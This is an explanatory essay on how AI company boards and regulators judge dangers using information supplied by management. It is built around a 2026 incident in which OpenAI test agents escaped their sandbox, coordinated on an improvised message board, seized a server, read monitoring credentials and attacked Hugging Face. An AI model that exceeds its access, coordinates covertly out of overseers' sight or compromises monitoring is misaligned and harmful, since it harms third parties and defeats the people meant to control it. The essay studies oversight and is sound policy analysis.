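Overseers of an AI company usually have to judge a danger from test results, incident summaries and explanations supplied by the people whose project they may have to stop, rather than evidence they gather themselves. Even if nobody lies, an engineer may not recognise a warning, or a manager may leave it out of a summary because it looks minor. Overseers may also be misled, as Helen Toner says Sam Altman misled the OpenAI board she sat on until 2023.

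The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly identified an "evidence dilemma". AI develops so fast that by the time the evidence for a decision exists, it may be too late to make the decision.

### False alarms and missed dangers

An overseer can raise a false alarm by intervening against a danger that turns out not to be real, or she can miss a real danger by letting it pass. If she demands more evidence before acting, she will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. She needs better information to reduce both.

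How much evidence an overseer needs depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose an intervention causes a loss of 5 units, as in the worked model, but always holds. She should intervene if the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the size of the harm, is more than 5.

| Harm if the danger is real | Act if the chance is above | False alarms for each real danger stopped, at that chance |
|---|---|---|
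| 20 | 25% | 3 |
| 100 | 5% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 199 |

The last column applies to warnings that only just justify acting. In the bottom row, the overseer would stop 199 sound projects for every dangerous one. Intervening would still be worthwhile, because the 200 interventions together would do no more harm than the one disaster they prevent.

Few boards would tolerate frequent false alarms for long. If each one also reduces the overseer's credibility by 5 units, the chance of a 100-unit harm must be about 9.5%, rather than 5%, to justify intervening. The threshold is lower for less disruptive interventions, so a two-day pause that does half a unit of damage is worth ordering at a chance of only 0.5%.

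When an overseer relies on the company for information, how much its reassurances should ease her concern depends on how often it reports real problems. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a project hides a danger that would cause 100 units of harm, and the company then reports no problem. If it would report nine in ten real problems, the chance falls to about 1% and she can leave the project alone. If it would report only half of them, the chance falls to about 5.3%, which is still enough to justify acting if a false alarm wouldn't damage her credibility. She can't tell which kind of company she is dealing with unless she sometimes checks its reports against another source.

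### What OpenAI saw before the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack came more than six weeks after the first warning. The middle column below is based on the technical report OpenAI published that August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI is publicly known to have told overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised | Nothing |
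| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that it did not need to stop | Nothing |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, and shut it down; tests resumed two days later | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the agents attacking Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unidentified AI agents; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected | Nothing |
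| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the tests, then to connect OpenAI's agents with the attack | Contact with the US government began at about this time |

OpenAI found the break-in to its own systems but needed Hugging Face's help to understand that its agents had attacked someone else. By then somebody had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

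An overseer who heard about the 27 June alert would have had two weeks to prevent the attack. But she might well have let the test continue, since the staff on call knew more than she did and saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has also not published how many such alerts it gets. If there are hundreds a month, a board that received them all would probably miss the important one.

This defence is weaker for 5 July. By then, agents had taken control of a server, and a pause until somebody could explain their behaviour would have done little harm. OpenAI did close the routes the agents had used and report the flaw to the software's maker, but it did not ask why its agents had worked together to exploit it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an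 earlier response", as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

No public record shows when OpenAI's board first heard about any of this. On 27 July a spokesperson said that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The committee therefore knew about the attack within about a week of OpenAI discovering it. Nothing published shows whether it had also heard about the traffic in May, the alert in June or the server in July.

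The record for outside authorities is also patchy:

- **United States.** An unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said OpenAI had been in contact with the government since it learned of the breach. The company confirmed that it had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no dates.
- **European Union.** Officials said OpenAI had briefed them before it made the attack public.
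- **California.** Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's senior staff must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter. Whether they mentioned the agents before 21 July is not public.
- **Australia.** The government says OpenAI took 84 days to report a separate break-in to the national health-care system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. That figure doesn't show how long OpenAI itself had known.

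In the worked model, acting now becomes better than waiting if more than about 71% of real dangers strike before the overseer has learned enough. The attack on Hugging Face was such a case, as far as anyone can tell. Anthropic's incidents were too, since the company found them by searching old test transcripts. But outsiders mostly hear about dangers that struck. Kolter testified that his committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed, and in those cases it may have caught a danger in time. So the public cases can't show whether the true share is above 71%.

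### What the later reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had used the message board. The public had thought only one or two agents were involved, so outside evaluators can add a great deal when a company gives them its records.

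However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period leaves out the sighting in May, the decision in June not to stop the test, and the decision to resume testing after the server's takeover. An overseer would learn the most about how the company handles warnings from those events. OpenAI's own report covers them, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains none of the employees' reasoning. We know that staff advised against stopping the test, but not what they thought the risk was.

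The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack. It found failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel has 40 independent experts but cannot demand evidence, so it presumably had to rely on what others disclosed.

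Investigators also have to decide what to ask. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from the test environment and the managers who approved it. They have a point, because a subpoena about what the agents did may not reveal who could have stopped the test. But the agents' behaviour matters too, because if the UN panel is right about training, a company with better managers and a more secure test environment could still build agents that try to escape.

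### Sources that management does not control

Developers largely decide what information reaches officials and outside researchers, as Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Four other sources of information could make overseers less dependent on management.

| Source | What it can reveal | Who can withdraw it | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
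| Staff who report concerns | Early doubts, and warnings that managers rejected | Managers can dismiss the person, within legal limits | Yes |
| Mandatory incident reports | Events that fit a legal definition | Lawmakers; the company first judges whether an event fits | Yes, in California and the EU |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company follows its own safety rules | The company, since nobody can enforce the accord | No audit publicly known |
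| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, long before a release | The company that grants access | Not publicly known to have started |

**Staff** can see a problem long before it appears in a report. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives that they were worried about how the company was monitoring new models during tests, according to a *New York Times* story reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible and did not add safeguards. There is no sign that the warning reached the board.

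California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, protects employees who give such warnings if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share what it receives with their directors at least once a quarter. That schedule is slow, because if an employee had used the channel on 27 May, the directors might not have heard until late August.

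The law does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may report. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been its contact with METR and Redwood, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The employees disputed the allegations in a public letter, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

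Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the employees shared, and a company has good reasons to protect secrets such as security flaws. But other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI could reduce this hesitation by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators and letting the safety committee review any dismissal that involves a conversation with an evaluator.

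**Incident reports** depend on how the rules define an incident rather than on one person's courage. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. It might fit a category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* raises the question of when a breach in a laboratory counts as an incident.

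Both deadlines start only when the company understands what has happened. OpenAI saw the unauthorised traffic on 26 May but didn't connect its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July, so for eight weeks it could have said nothing and still complied with a strict deadline for reporting the attack. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, which Bonta could have demanded in 2025, would apply whether or not anyone understood the escape. Regulators would receive many false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm when the only action required is sending a form.

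Fear of punishment could make companies slower to investigate or report. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warns in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically led to penalties or shutdowns. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI company could get similar protection for promptly reporting near misses, but not for attacks that harm others.

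The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but nobody can enforce it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the companies still had to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, we don't know whether an auditor would see raw test logs or only a description of a company's procedures.

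It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The signatories of the accord could set up a similar fund without a new law. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because testing an AI model depends much more on judgement than measuring smoke does.

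**Embedded evaluators** would work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised this in September. These evaluators could notice a problem during a test instead of reading about it afterwards. But they might not have understood the traffic in May, since OpenAI's own staff did not. They would also rely on the company's monitoring, which an attack can compromise. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

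American bank supervisors have placed examiners inside large banks for decades, with mixed results. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its examiners had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that they often deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect similar trouble at AI laboratories, because supervisors depend on the company for access and for help understanding what they see, and may have worked there or hope to. They suggest publishing every limit on supervisors' access and making supervisors wait before taking a job at the laboratory.

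Embedded evaluators would help a board most if they could report to its safety committee without a manager's permission. Otherwise they would only give management better information, and the directors would still have to wait for management to pass it on.

### Why overseers wait, and why they overreact

An overseer can have enough information and still misjudge it. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied one common error. They asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself be fatal. People stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child.

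Someone who wanted only to give the child the best chance of survival would accept up to nine deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine. Most people gave a much lower figure, and the reluctant ones accepted about five on average. They preferred a larger risk from doing nothing to a smaller one from their own action, which psychologists call omission bias. People became even more reluctant when told that the vaccine was dangerous only to certain children, whom no test could identify, although the overall risk was the same. Similarly, a director who knows that a fact is missing may wait for it even when it can't arrive before the release.

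These were hypothetical choices about a child's life, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a boardroom. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that such questions had not measured the bias properly, and they found little sign of it in their own experiments. Baron and Ritov defended their result. An overseer also has a more ordinary reason to do nothing, since people may blame her if she acts.

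The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore put off unpopular choices, pass them to someone else, or join whichever side is becoming popular. A director who waits can also pass on the blame if something goes wrong, by saying the company's staff had advised her that it was safe.

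A disaster reverses these incentives, because having done nothing is now the obvious mistake. In 2002, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found a similar change in how people judge regret. They described two football coaches who each lost a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it alone. When the teams had also lost their previous match, people thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret.

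Memories of a disaster can have this effect for decades. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that officials thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The officials feared that people would blame them for another 1918, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people within months. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the vaccinations when some of those people developed a rare paralysing illness.

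It is too early to say whether overseers have overreacted to the attack on Hugging Face. Members of Congress introduced two bills on powerful AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The timing looks hasty, but one of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, built on a draft from June and would fill gaps by requiring incident reports and independent audits. New evidence can justify a much stronger response than seemed reasonable a month earlier. A proposal is more suspect if it would not have prevented the attack, or if it punishes one company for a weakness that others share.

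Blame can also push overseers towards holding a company back. A regulator must approve a drug before it can be sold. People harmed by an approved drug know whom to blame, while those who die waiting for a good one often never learn that it could have saved them. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have long argued that this makes the agency too slow to approve drugs.

A board could use the same effect to correct a bias towards waiting. If every high-risk test or major release needed approval from a majority of the safety committee, a member with doubts could no longer let one go ahead by saying nothing. This might make the committee too cautious, so it should also record the downsides of each delay and what it learned from the extra time.
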